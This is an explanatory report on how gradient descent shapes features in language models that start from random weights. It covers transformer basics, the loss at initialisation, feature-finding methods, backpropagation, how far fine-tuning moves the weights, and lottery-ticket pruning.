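# How gradient descent finds meaning-level features in language models that start from random parameters

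## What a language model is before and after training

A language model is a computer program that takes text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. These numbers start random. Training then adjusts them by gradient descent, which makes many small changes, each in the direction that most quickly makes the predictions less wrong. Nobody writes grammar or facts into the parameters, yet researchers have found quantities inside trained models that rise when, for example, a sentence is in the past tense or is about a particular bridge.

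### From text to vectors and back

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with a fixed number. In SDSU lecture slides on building a small GPT-type model, "every effort moves" becomes 16833, 3626, 6100, from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The training targets are the same text shifted by one token, "effort moves you" (3626, 6100, 345). The correct answer at each position is therefore the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

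Token numbers are arbitrary, so the model first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. This vector, called the token's embedding, might have 768 entries in a small model and several thousand in a large one. The entries are also parameters and start out random, so before training the embedding of "kitten" is no closer to that of "cat" than to that of "tariff".

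The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard arithmetic. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by matrices of parameters to produce a query, a key and a value. The match between a position's query and the keys at its own and earlier positions determines a set of weights, and the position receives the weighted average of the corresponding values. In "The keys to the cabinet", only attention can carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model has to predict "is" or "are". The second part, the feed-forward network or MLP, handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that gives it more entries, applies a non-linear function to each entry,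 and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to its original size.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, and this running sum is the residual stream. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) puts it formally, the state after layer $\ell$ is the starting embedding plus every update so far:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \text{(all updates from attention and feed-forward parts up to layer } \ell).$$

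At each position, later layers get all their information about the text from these sums, either at that position or at earlier ones, so the residual stream is the obvious place to look for what the model has computed so far.

After the last layer, a second table (the unembedding) turns the final vector into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) compares the two tables. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, uses one table for both purposes. In Pythia, a family of open models released with copies saved throughout training (checkpoints), the tables are separate and can diverge.

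### The loss, and what an untrained model does

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. At each position it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and training averages this over many positions. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, one in a thousand gives 6.9, and a probability of one gives zero. Backpropagation then computes which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss.

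Random initialization is the choice of random starting values for a model's parameters. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) gives a common default from Hugging Face's software library, which draws each entry of the weight matrices independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, and sets the biases (constants added during the computation) to 0. About two thirds of the weights then lie between −0.02 and 0.02.

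With weights like these the scores for different tokens come out close together, and the model spreads its probability almost evenly. If the spread were perfectly even over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, each would get $1/V$ and the loss would be $\ln V$ on any text whatever. For 50,000 tokens that is 10.8. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, derive the correction for real random weights. If the scores vary from token to token with variance $s^2$, the expected loss is about

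$$\ln V + \frac{s^2}{2}.$$

How much this adds to the starting loss depends on how the parameters are initialized. Some newer methods shrink the scores as the model gets wider, and in Schaeffer and Koyejo's example the excess is 0.0031 nats at a width of 4,096. The older default draws parameters with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the output table is drawn the same way and the final vector is rescaled to the usual length, a width of 2,048 gives $s^2 = 0.02^2 \times 2048 \approx 0.82$ and a starting loss of about 11.2. So 10.8 is a good estimate of the starting loss, though a fresh model can start slightly above it.

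*Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) found nearly uniform predictions at the first checkpoint of a small model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The test used the phrase "They ___ to the" with 71 different verbs in the gap. The entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, was 98.3% of the maximum, and the choice of verb made no systematic difference. Training has to lower the loss from this starting point. If a model narrowed 50,000 tokens to 50 equally likely ones at each position, with the right one always among them, its loss would be ln 50, or about 3.9.

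Although an untrained model spreads probability almost evenly over tokens, the same token can rank first for many different inputs. Li and colleagues gave 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters and recorded which token ranked first. With one random seed (the number that fixes the random draws), a single token ranked first for 10.2% of the longest sequences. With another seed, a different token led, at 6.35%. The paper's abstract describes some tokens as getting probabilities "orders of magnitude larger", but these figures measure how often a token ranks first, not how probable it is. On the same approximation as above, the highest-scoring of 50,000 tokens gets about 30 times its even share, which is only 0.06%. Li and colleagues attribute the effect to the feed-forward parts, which push the vectors for all inputs towards one shared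 direction, and to attention, which strengthens this push, so the same token often ranks first by a small margin. The effect also varies a lot with the architecture. In a small Llama-style model, no token ranked first more than 0.09% of the time. A random transformer can therefore be biased towards a particular token before training, but which token depends on the seed and carries no information about language.

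### What a feature is

A trained model's parameters stay fixed while it runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes, and they change with the input. In this report, a feature is a direction in activation space whose strength tracks some property of the input. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write the strength as the inner product $\langle w, r \rangle$ of a direction $w$ with the residual stream $r$ at one layer and position. The inner product is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. For example, if $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the feature has strength 5 in the activation $(3, 4)$ and strength 0 in the activation $(4, -3)$.

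Any direction gives a number this way, whether the network is random or trained. A direction is a feature if its number correlates with some property of the text. Directions are a natural way to represent such properties because the next layer starts with a matrix multiplication, which is a batch of inner products, so it can extract a property that lies along a direction in a single step.

A single activation has components along many such directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats. Representations of different cats end up in the same region of the space because they all score high on features like "furriness" and "pointy-earedness".

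The simplest features track a token. A feature for "bank" would respond to both river banks and savings banks, because it depends only on the string. Spelling features, such as one found in a small Pythia model for words beginning with "w", are hardly more abstract.

Grammatical features depend on context, because a token such as "walk" can be a noun or a verb. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on simple children's stories and could read each word's part of speech and role in the sentence from the models. Languages can also share a grammatical feature. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and found one feature that was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 of the tested languages that mark it.

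A meaning-level feature tracks what a text is about or says, however it is worded. "The shop shut for good" and "our local store went out of business" have no word in common, but a feature for businesses closing should respond to both and not to "she shut the shop door". The best-known candidate is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its strength, the model's output drifted towards the bridge. The border between meaning and grammar is blurry, since plural marking also conveys something about the world. But to distinguish a feature that follows content from one that follows words, a test has to vary the wording independently of the content.

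*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong claim, that models represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. There are clear counterexamples to the strong claim, such as the circle in which several models arrange the days of the week. The weak claim is well supported but so loose that hardly any result could count against it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and set of test texts.

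Features can also outnumber the neurons (single entries of an activation vector) that carry them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes superposition, the idea that $d$ neurons hold many more than $d$ features on directions that overlap slightly. This works if only a few features are active at any moment. Superposition also makes single neurons hard to interpret. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a neuron from earlier work on a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

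### Three ways to look for features

A linear probe is a simple predictor fitted to a model's activations. Researchers collect texts with a known property, record the activations, and find the direction that best predicts the property. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the information may still be present, because the researcher may have tested for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues recount the standard example, a model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player to move, reached 99% on the same kind of activations.

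Sparse autoencoders do without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions $v_i$ and rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few of them,

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \epsilon(x),$$

where $b$ is a constant, the strengths $f_i$ are mostly zero and $\epsilon$ is the part left over. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each entry, or have another language model describe them. The method can turn up features nobody thought to look for, but the dictionary is not an inventory of what the model "really" contains. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, and only 30% of some 131,000 entries were common to them.

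The method also finds features that look interpretable in models that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran it on trained Pythia models and on randomized copies. In many settings, the features from both got similar scores for how well an automatic description fitted them. A high score is therefore no evidence that training produced a feature, and an untrained copy of the model is needed for comparison. The features did differ in what they responded to. In the random models they mostly responded to one token or a handful at every depth, while in the trained models they responded to more distinct tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a crude measure of how abstract a feature is.

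Researchers can test whether a feature affects a model's output by changing an activation while the model runs, for instance by removing the feature from the residual stream or strengthening it. If the next-token probabilities change as expected, the feature's direction has a causal role, which a probe cannot establish. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed the features that several languages share, the performance of their grammar probes on Llama-3-8B fell to 61% on average, close to chance. This result shows what information the probes used, so the researchers also changed tense, number and gender features during translation to test the effect on the model's own output. They sometimes set these features to strengths well outside the range that occurs in practice, and such large changes show what a direction can do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary text. *Understanding Unreliability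 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that directions can shift between layers or languages, so an intervention that works in one layer or language may fail in another.

Researchers can use these tools to describe a trained or untrained model at one moment, but two questions remain. The first is where the features come from. Training may have picked out something like them that was already in the random parameters, gradient descent may have built them, or they may be a copy of statistics in the text. The second is whether a meaning-level feature amounts to word meaning or only to a very good record of which words go together, and philosophers disagree about what would even count as an answer. The questions are separate because gradient descent could build a new feature that records only which words go together, and a feature copied from word statistics might still be enough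 for meaning.

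## How a gradient step assigns credit, and why its changes are local

Each step of gradient descent requires the slope of the loss at the current parameters. Finding that slope means working out how much each of perhaps billions of parameters contributed to an error. This is the credit assignment problem, and backpropagation solves it with the chain rule of calculus.

### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

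Take a network with an input vector $x$, one hidden layer, and an output layer that gives one score per token:

$$z = Wx, \qquad h = \varphi(z), \qquad s = Vh, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(s).$$

Here $W$ and $V$ are weight matrices and $\varphi$ is a non-linear function applied to each entry. The loss is again $L = -\ln p_c$, where $c$ is the correct token.

The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of token $k$ is

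$$e_k = p_k - y_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. In other words, the error is the probability the model gave minus the probability it should have given. Because each score is $s_k = \sum_j V_{kj} h_j$, the slope for a second-layer weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V_{kj}} = e_k\, h_j.$$

A first-layer weight affects the loss only through the hidden entry it feeds. That entry $h_j$ affects every score $s_k$ with strength $V_{kj}$, so the effects on the loss add up:

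$$d_j = \varphi'(z_j) \sum_k e_k V_{kj}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ji}} = d_j\, x_i.$$

Gradient descent then subtracts from each weight its slope times a small number $\eta$, called the learning rate. In both layers, a weight's update is $-\eta$ times the activation entering it, times the error signal passed back through any later weights. A deeper network repeats the second calculation once per layer.

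Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet" and the next word is "are". The model gives "are" a probability of 0.3 and "is" a probability of 0.6, so the errors are −0.7 and +0.6. One hidden entry has the value 2, and its outgoing weights are 0.5 to "are", −0.2 to "is" and zero to everything else. With a learning rate of 0.1, its weight to "are" rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.14, and its weight to "is" falls by 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.12. The error signal reaching the hidden entry is 0.5 × (−0.7) + (−0.2) × 0.6 = −0.47. If $\varphi'$ is 1 there, a first-layer weight with an incoming activation of 1 rises by 0.047.

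This hidden entry already pushed the prediction towards "are", so the step makes it more active in similar contexts. If its outgoing weights had the opposite signs, the step would have made it less active. If they were all zero, the first-layer weight would not have changed. Credit for an error therefore reaches a weight only through computation that already exists. The weight must receive a nonzero input, and the computation after it must carry its effect to the output.

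In a model with separate input and output tables, the input embedding of "kitten" gets an error signal only when "kitten" appears in the training batch. Random starting values are necessary because two hidden entries that began with identical weights would get identical updates and stay identical. If every weight began at zero, no error signal would reach the first layer. With random weights, the first changes to $W$ depend on the random values in $V$, which lies between $W$ and the output.

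The residual stream helps error signals reach a transformer's early layers, because part of each signal passes back along it without going through the weights of the layers in between. Attention also carries error signals between positions, so errors in predicting later words can assign credit to an early word's activations.

### The smallest case

The smallest network with this structure has one weight in each layer and no non-linearity. The input is 1, the output is the product $uv$, the target is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-uv)^2$. If the steps are infinitely small, gradient descent follows two equations:

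$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(1-uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(1-uv).$$

A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error, $1-uv$, multiplied by the other weight. If both weights are zero, neither changes, even though the loss is 0.5 and perfect solutions such as $u = v = 1$ exist. If only one is zero, say $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, then $u$ starts to grow at once.

Suppose both weights start at the same small positive value $a$. They stay equal, and their product $q = uv$ follows the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it reaches a ceiling:

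$$\frac{dq}{dt} = 2q(1-q), \qquad \frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{a^2}{1-a^2}\,e^{2t}.$$

The product $q$ reaches one half after a waiting time of $t = \tfrac12 \ln\!\big((1-a^2)/a^2\big)$, which is very close to $\ln(1/a)$ for small $a$. The wait is 4.6 for $a = 0.01$ and 6.9 for $a = 0.001$, so each tenfold reduction in the starting size $a$ adds about 2.3.

For most of that time the loss hardly changes. In the run from 0.01, the product rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 during the first half of the wait, while the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The product later takes 2.2 units of time to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, whatever its starting value. A loss curve from a small start looks like a long period without learning followed by a sudden gain, but the product grows at a nearly constant percentage rate during the flat part.

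Runs that start from $u = v = 0.001$ and $u = v = 0.9$ follow the same equation along the same path. The run from 0.001 reaches $u = v = 0.01$ after 2.3 units of time, and from then on it is identical to a run that starts there. Later it passes through $u = v = 0.9$ as well. The run from 0.9 looks like refinement because the product is already 0.81, while the run from 0.001 looks like creation because the output is nearly zero at first. Refining a computation and creating one can thus be the same process from different starting sizes, and part of the dispute over whether training selects features or builds them is about how small a computation should count as a feature.

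The example can't settle that dispute because there is only one thing to learn in it, whereas a real feature also has a direction, which training may change. The signs of the starting values also matter. If the two weights start with equal sizes and opposite signs, both shrink towards zero and training gets stuck.

### Slopes, curvature and step size

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point in parameter space. It contains no information about a better solution elsewhere, and it doesn't even say how far the present slope continues. For a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient $g$, the loss is approximately

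$$L(\theta - \eta g) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\, \|g\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The gain grows in proportion to $\eta$, but where the loss curves upwards, the penalty grows with its square. Beyond some step size the step overshoots and the loss rises.

In the $u \cdot v$ example, a step with $\eta = 0.1$ from $u = v = 0.9$ lowers the loss from 0.018 to 0.013. A step with $\eta = 1.2$ from the same point overshoots to a product of 1.22 and a loss of 0.025, and the next step overshoots the other way, to a product of 0.66 and a loss of 0.058. Close to $u = v = 1$, the steps converge only if $\eta$ is below 1. The pair $u = 10$, $v = 0.1$ also gives a product of 1, but the curvature there is about 50 times larger, so $\eta$ has to stay below 0.02. The largest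 usable step size therefore depends on the current parameters, even among settings that compute the same output.

Most developers train language models with a variant of Adam, a method that divides a running average of each parameter's slopes by their recent typical size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) shows that when the slopes are fairly steady, each parameter moves by about $\eta$ per step, however shallow its slope, and that with the usual settings it can't move by more than about $10\eta$. So in the $u \cdot v$ example, starting from 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.001, Adam would need only a few hundred steps to bring the product to one half, compared with about 6,900 for plain gradient descent. But Adam still uses only slopes from the current point and from points the run has recently passed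 through, and it can't move a weight whose slope has always been exactly zero.

### Parity: when slopes carry almost no signal

For some tasks, the slopes are nearly useless. In the parity problem, the input is a string of $n$ bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of $k$ bits has an odd sum. If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, the label is the product of the bits in the subset.

With two relevant bits, the four equally common inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the labels 1, −1, −1 and 1. If a weight linking the first bit directly to the output starts at zero, its slope is the average of that bit times the label. The products are 1, −1, 1 and −1, which average to zero. The second bit also gives zero. In general, the parity of any wrong subset has zero correlation with the label, even if the subset contains all but one of the right bits, so a learner that relies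 on these correlations gets no signal from a partly correct guess.

Hidden units with random weights pick up only a very faint trace of the answer. In a standard two-layer setup with an even $k$, the average slopes that separate relevant bits from irrelevant ones shrink roughly as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. For $n = 101$ bits and a subset of $k = 6$, that is about 0.00001. Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples leaves random noise of around $1/\sqrt{B}$, so a single step would need about ten billion examples to show the signal clearly.

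In principle, a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the six bits, because there are about 1.3 billion possible subsets and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving systems of linear equations, finds the subset from little more than a hundred examples. Gradient descent can also learn parities of a few bits, because the faint signals add up over many steps, but the number of steps it needs grows steeply with $k$. Ordinary text is much easier for gradient descent to learn from, since a single word such as "kitten" already makes some later words more likely.

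### Measuring which parameters lower the loss

Loss Change Allocation measures credit directly in a real training run. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, split every change in the loss among the parameters. For a small step, the change is approximately a sum over parameters of slope times movement:

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i.$$

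Each term is one parameter's share of the change in loss. A parameter counts as helping if its share is negative, meaning its movement lowered the loss, and as hurting if its share is positive. Lan and colleagues computed the slopes on the whole training set, although the training used small batches. Curvature often made the simple formula inaccurate, so they also computed slopes at points inside each step, until the shares added up to within 1% of the true change in loss over the run.

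They applied the method to small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits and on small photographs. In an average step, only 50 to 58% of the parameters with a non-zero share helped. Most parameters helped in about half of the steps and hurt in the rest, so the progress didn't come from a fixed group. In one network trained on photographs, the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps. Noisy batches, momentum (which keeps a parameter moving in its earlier direction) and steps too large for the curvature can all move a parameter in the wrong direction. The loss falls because the helpful movements slightly outweigh the harmful ones.

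Some pixels in the digit images are never on, and the first-layer weights attached to them never helped or hurt in these results. This follows directly from the backpropagation rule, because no activation ever entered those weights.

The method measures changes in the loss exactly, but it doesn't measure how important a parameter is. In the $u \cdot v$ example, if $v$ stays frozen at 1 while $u$ learns, $u$ gets all the credit for the fall in loss, even though the output depends on both. The 50 to 58% figure may not hold for language models, because it comes from far smaller networks that processed images.

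### Small steps and long runs

Small steps can add up to a large change in the weights. In the $u \cdot v$ example, a run from 0.001 ends with both weights a thousand times larger, however small each step is. In a real model, a weight that starts at 0.02 can double in about 70 Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, if the steps all go the same way. At 0.000003, a rate Miahi and Belilovsky use for fine-tuning, the same change takes nearly 7,000 steps.

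In the lazy regime, training does end near its starting parameters, and the network fits its data while its internal features hardly change. But a small move in parameter space can still change behaviour a lot, because in a wide network, tiny coordinated changes to thousands of weights can add up to a large change in one activation. Each step of gradient descent is local in the sense that it uses only the slope at the current point. "Local" can also mean that the step is short, that the whole run covers little distance, or that the model's behaviour changes little, but gradient descent doesn't guarantee any of these.

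Later training tends to adjust existing features rather than build new ones, and an extension of the $u \cdot v$ example gives one reason. Suppose the output is the sum of two routes, $u_1v_1 + u_2v_2$, and the target is still 1. If the two weights within each route start equal, both products grow at the same percentage rate at every moment, because both rates depend on the same remaining error. The ratio between the products never changes. If an established route starts with a product of 0.81 and a new one with 0.0001, they end at about 0.9999 and 0.00012. The established route removes nearly all the error, so the new route stops growing while its product is still negligible.

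This holds only when the established route can produce the right output. If it is inactive on the new inputs or computes the wrong thing, the error remains and the new route keeps growing. So we should expect a tendency, strongest when the new task resembles what the model already does. Developers strengthen this tendency by choosing small learning rates for late training. Miahi and Belilovsky put typical rates for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning at 100 to 1,000 times lower than those for pretraining, the original training on general text.

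### How far fine-tuning moves a model

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on much less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes those that receive a high reward more likely. If fine-tuning mostly adjusts what the model has already learned, the parameters should not have to change much.

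Early support came from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains only an addition to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, so the addition is zero at first and the model's output is unchanged. Training can still begin, for the same reason it can begin from $u = 0$, $v = 1$.

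LoRA often works about as well as training all the weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 report by Schulman and colleagues that even rank 1 can be enough for reinforcement learning. These results show that a good solution exists close to the original model, in a very restricted set of directions, but not that unrestricted fine-tuning ends up at such a solution.

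Ordinary fine-tuning, even when unrestricted, leaves a model's weights close to where they started, but longer or harder training can move them far away. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, compared the weights of seven released base models with those of their instruction-following versions. The cosine similarity was at least 0.99 in every case, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated models score about 0. It was only 0.20 to 0.60 for three models that had much longer further training on mathematics or code.

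The shape of the change is harder to interpret. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that updates from reinforcement learning used over 99% of the possible rank, far from a rank-8 change. Altaf's measurements help to reconcile this with the success of LoRA. One supervised update had 97% of the maximum number of directions, close to the 99.6% for pure noise, but its strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries), against 0.6% for noise. The updates had a few strong directions and many weak ones. This concentration is not evidence of meaningful learning, because training on text with scrambled word order produced the most concentrated updates.

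#### Few parameters, or few visible changes?

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include several methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Ignoring differences of up to 0.00001, reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged. The parameters that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all the matrices, and two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of them, compared with 37% expected by chance.

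Mukherjee and colleagues then trained only the parameters that had changed in a full run and froze the rest. The new model did slightly better than the original on average, and every parameter matched the original's to within 0.0001. That tolerance is loose, because at a typical learning rate of 0.000001, a weight needs about 100 steps in one direction to move by 0.0001. They argued that few parameters changed because the training text was similar to what the model already produced. Consistent with this, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the parameters unchanged.

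Later work found that rounding explains much of this. These models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. If an update to a weight $w$ is smaller than about $|w|/256$, the result rounds back to the old value. For a weight of 0.01 the threshold is about 0.00004, while an Adam step at a learning rate of 0.000003 moves the weight by about 0.000003. The stored number would change only after about 13 steps in the same direction.

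Miahi and Belilovsky measured this in models from three families. At each step, about 99% of the parameters had a non-zero slope, yet about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same. So the training signal reached nearly every weight, but rounding hid most of the changes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this most directly in *RL's Razor*. When they repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the model performed just as well and no block of parameters stayed unchanged. In Altaf's first round of ordinary fine-tuning runs, which kept the weights in bf16, 77 to 98% of the weights never changed. After a switch to 32 bits, practically all of them changed.

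Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the changes look sparse but argue that it doesn't fully explain the pattern. They recounted by comparing the stored bf16 values exactly, and found 36 to 92% of parameters unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, as the rounding account predicts. But typical training software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes can accumulate until they become visible in bf16, so they argue that something else must determine where visible changes occur. In five runs from the same starting model, with different data and methods, the visible changes fell in similar places. The overlap disappeared when they rotated the weight matrices without changing the model's output.

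Some of this agreement could come from rounding. All five runs began with the same weights, and a small weight needs a smaller update before its rounded value changes, so the same small weights would tend to change visibly in every run. A rotation also alters the sizes of individual weights, so the rotation test doesn't fully separate the two explanations. The original claim that reinforcement learning trains only a small subnetwork is probably wrong as a description of the training process, although most weights do move very little.

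#### A short distance can matter a great deal

Weight changes hidden by rounding can still affect what a model does. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters one training step at a learning rate of 0.000001. On 64 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the 32-bit model went from 17% correct to 84%. The copy rounded to bf16 remained at 19% through three successive steps. The improvement came from tiny changes to nearly all the weights, and rounding removed it. This is a single experiment in a preprint, but it fits the idea that late training adjusts what already exists in the model, because one step of that size is unlikely to have built the ability to solve such puzzles from nothing.

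The direction of a weight change matters as well as its size. When Altaf added random noise the size of a real fine-tuning update to a model's weights, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60% to 5%. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the size of the weight change is a poor predictor of how much a model forgets. In small networks trained on a new image task, it accounted for 34% of the variation in how much of an old skill they lost, while the shift in output probabilities on the new task (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) accounted for 96%. In language models, the same measure accounted for 71%.

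Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning changes a model only mildly because it trains on the model's own answers. It can reward only answers the model already gives with some probability, so training shifts probability among existing behaviours. Supervised examples can train the model to give answers it would almost never produce. This explanation concerns outputs, and different internal features can produce the same output. Neither the explanation nor a comparison of weights therefore shows directly that the old features survived. Researchers have to track the features from one checkpoint to the next to show that.

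## The view that training selects what random parameters already contain

A gradient step can only strengthen or weaken computation that a network already performs, like the hidden entry that happened to favour "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A large random network performs a huge number of such accidental computations, and some of them must be useful. On the selection view, training mostly amplifies the useful ones and suppresses the rest, so the features of a trained language model were already present, in some form, in its random starting parameters.

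### Lottery tickets

The best-known evidence comes from pruning, which means setting some of a network's weights permanently to zero. Researchers could already remove over 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but a network that sparse usually learned badly from a fresh random start. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found starting values from which it learned well. Their procedure has four steps:

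1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network as usual.
3. Prune the weights that ended up smallest. The record of which weights stay is called the mask.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their saved starting values, and train this smaller network on its own.

They usually repeated the cycle, pruning about a fifth of the remaining weights each time. In a 266,000-weight network for recognizing handwritten digits, the version with 21% of the weights left reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. The pruned versions were at least as accurate as the full network until only about 3% of the weights were left. On small photographs, the pruned networks learned up to 3.5 times faster and scored up to 3.5 percentage points higher.

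As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random values for the surviving weights. In the digit network with 21% of its weights, learning then took 2.5 times as long and accuracy was half a percentage point lower. So the result depends on the original values as well as the pattern of connections. They call a subnetwork with such fortunate initial values a winning ticket. They hypothesize that a large random network contains a subnetwork that, when trained alone, matches the full network's accuracy in no more training time.

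The experiment doesn't show that some subnetwork is already decent at the task and that training merely reinforces it, though people often make this stronger claim. Winning tickets still need training, and their weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they were good starting points rather than nearly finished solutions. The mask also contains information from the data, because it comes from a fully trained network. Frankle and Carbin do suggest that ordinary gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, but they call this an untested conjecture. A subnetwork that learns well alone might change quite differently when trained together with all the other weights.

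The result also gets weaker in larger networks. In one of Frankle and Carbin's deeper image networks, the original values made little difference until more than 80% of the weights had been removed, and the method found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate unless the rate was raised gradually. Frankle, Carbin and two co-authors later found that in large image networks, the subnetworks reached full accuracy only if their weights were rewound to values from early in training instead of the original random values. Those first training steps seem to add something important that the random values alone don't supply.

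### Pruning without training

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) left the weights at their random initial values. Their method, edge-popup, gives each weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, say the top 30%. Backpropagation adjusts only the scores. A score rises when increasing its weight's magnitude would lower the loss. Unselected weights also have their scores updated, so they can be selected later.

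The hardest test was ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. From a random network with 69 million weights, edge-popup selected 20.6 million that classified 73.3% of the images correctly, as many as a trained network with 21.8 million weights. Training all 69 million weights gave 78.1%. The selected weights reached 73.3% when the random weights had equal size and random signs, but only 68% when they were normally distributed.

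Counting makes this less surprising. There are about $10^{29}$ ways to keep 50 weights out of 100. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being good enough, and there are $S$ subnetworks, then the probability that none is good enough is roughly

$$(1-q)^S,$$

which is close to zero once $S$ is much larger than $1/q$. As a network gets wider, $S$ grows extremely fast. This is only an intuition, since subnetworks share weights and their chances aren't independent.

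Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They show how to prune a random network with twice as many layers as a target network so that it copies the target, one weight at a time. The target can be any network with bounded weights. For example, a weight in the target might be 0.37. In the random network, a path through two weights multiplies its input by their product. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, about one path in a hundred has a product within 0.01 of 0.37. The unit between the two weights is a ReLU, which passes positive values on and turns negative values into zero. Half of the matching paths therefore work for positive inputs (both weights positive) and half for negative inputs (both weights negative). Keeping one of each and pruning the rest gives the random network its copy of the weight.

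Later proofs combine several paths for each weight, which greatly reduces the width required. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, and one usually adds up to within 0.00001 of a target weight such as 0.37. As a result, the extra width grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

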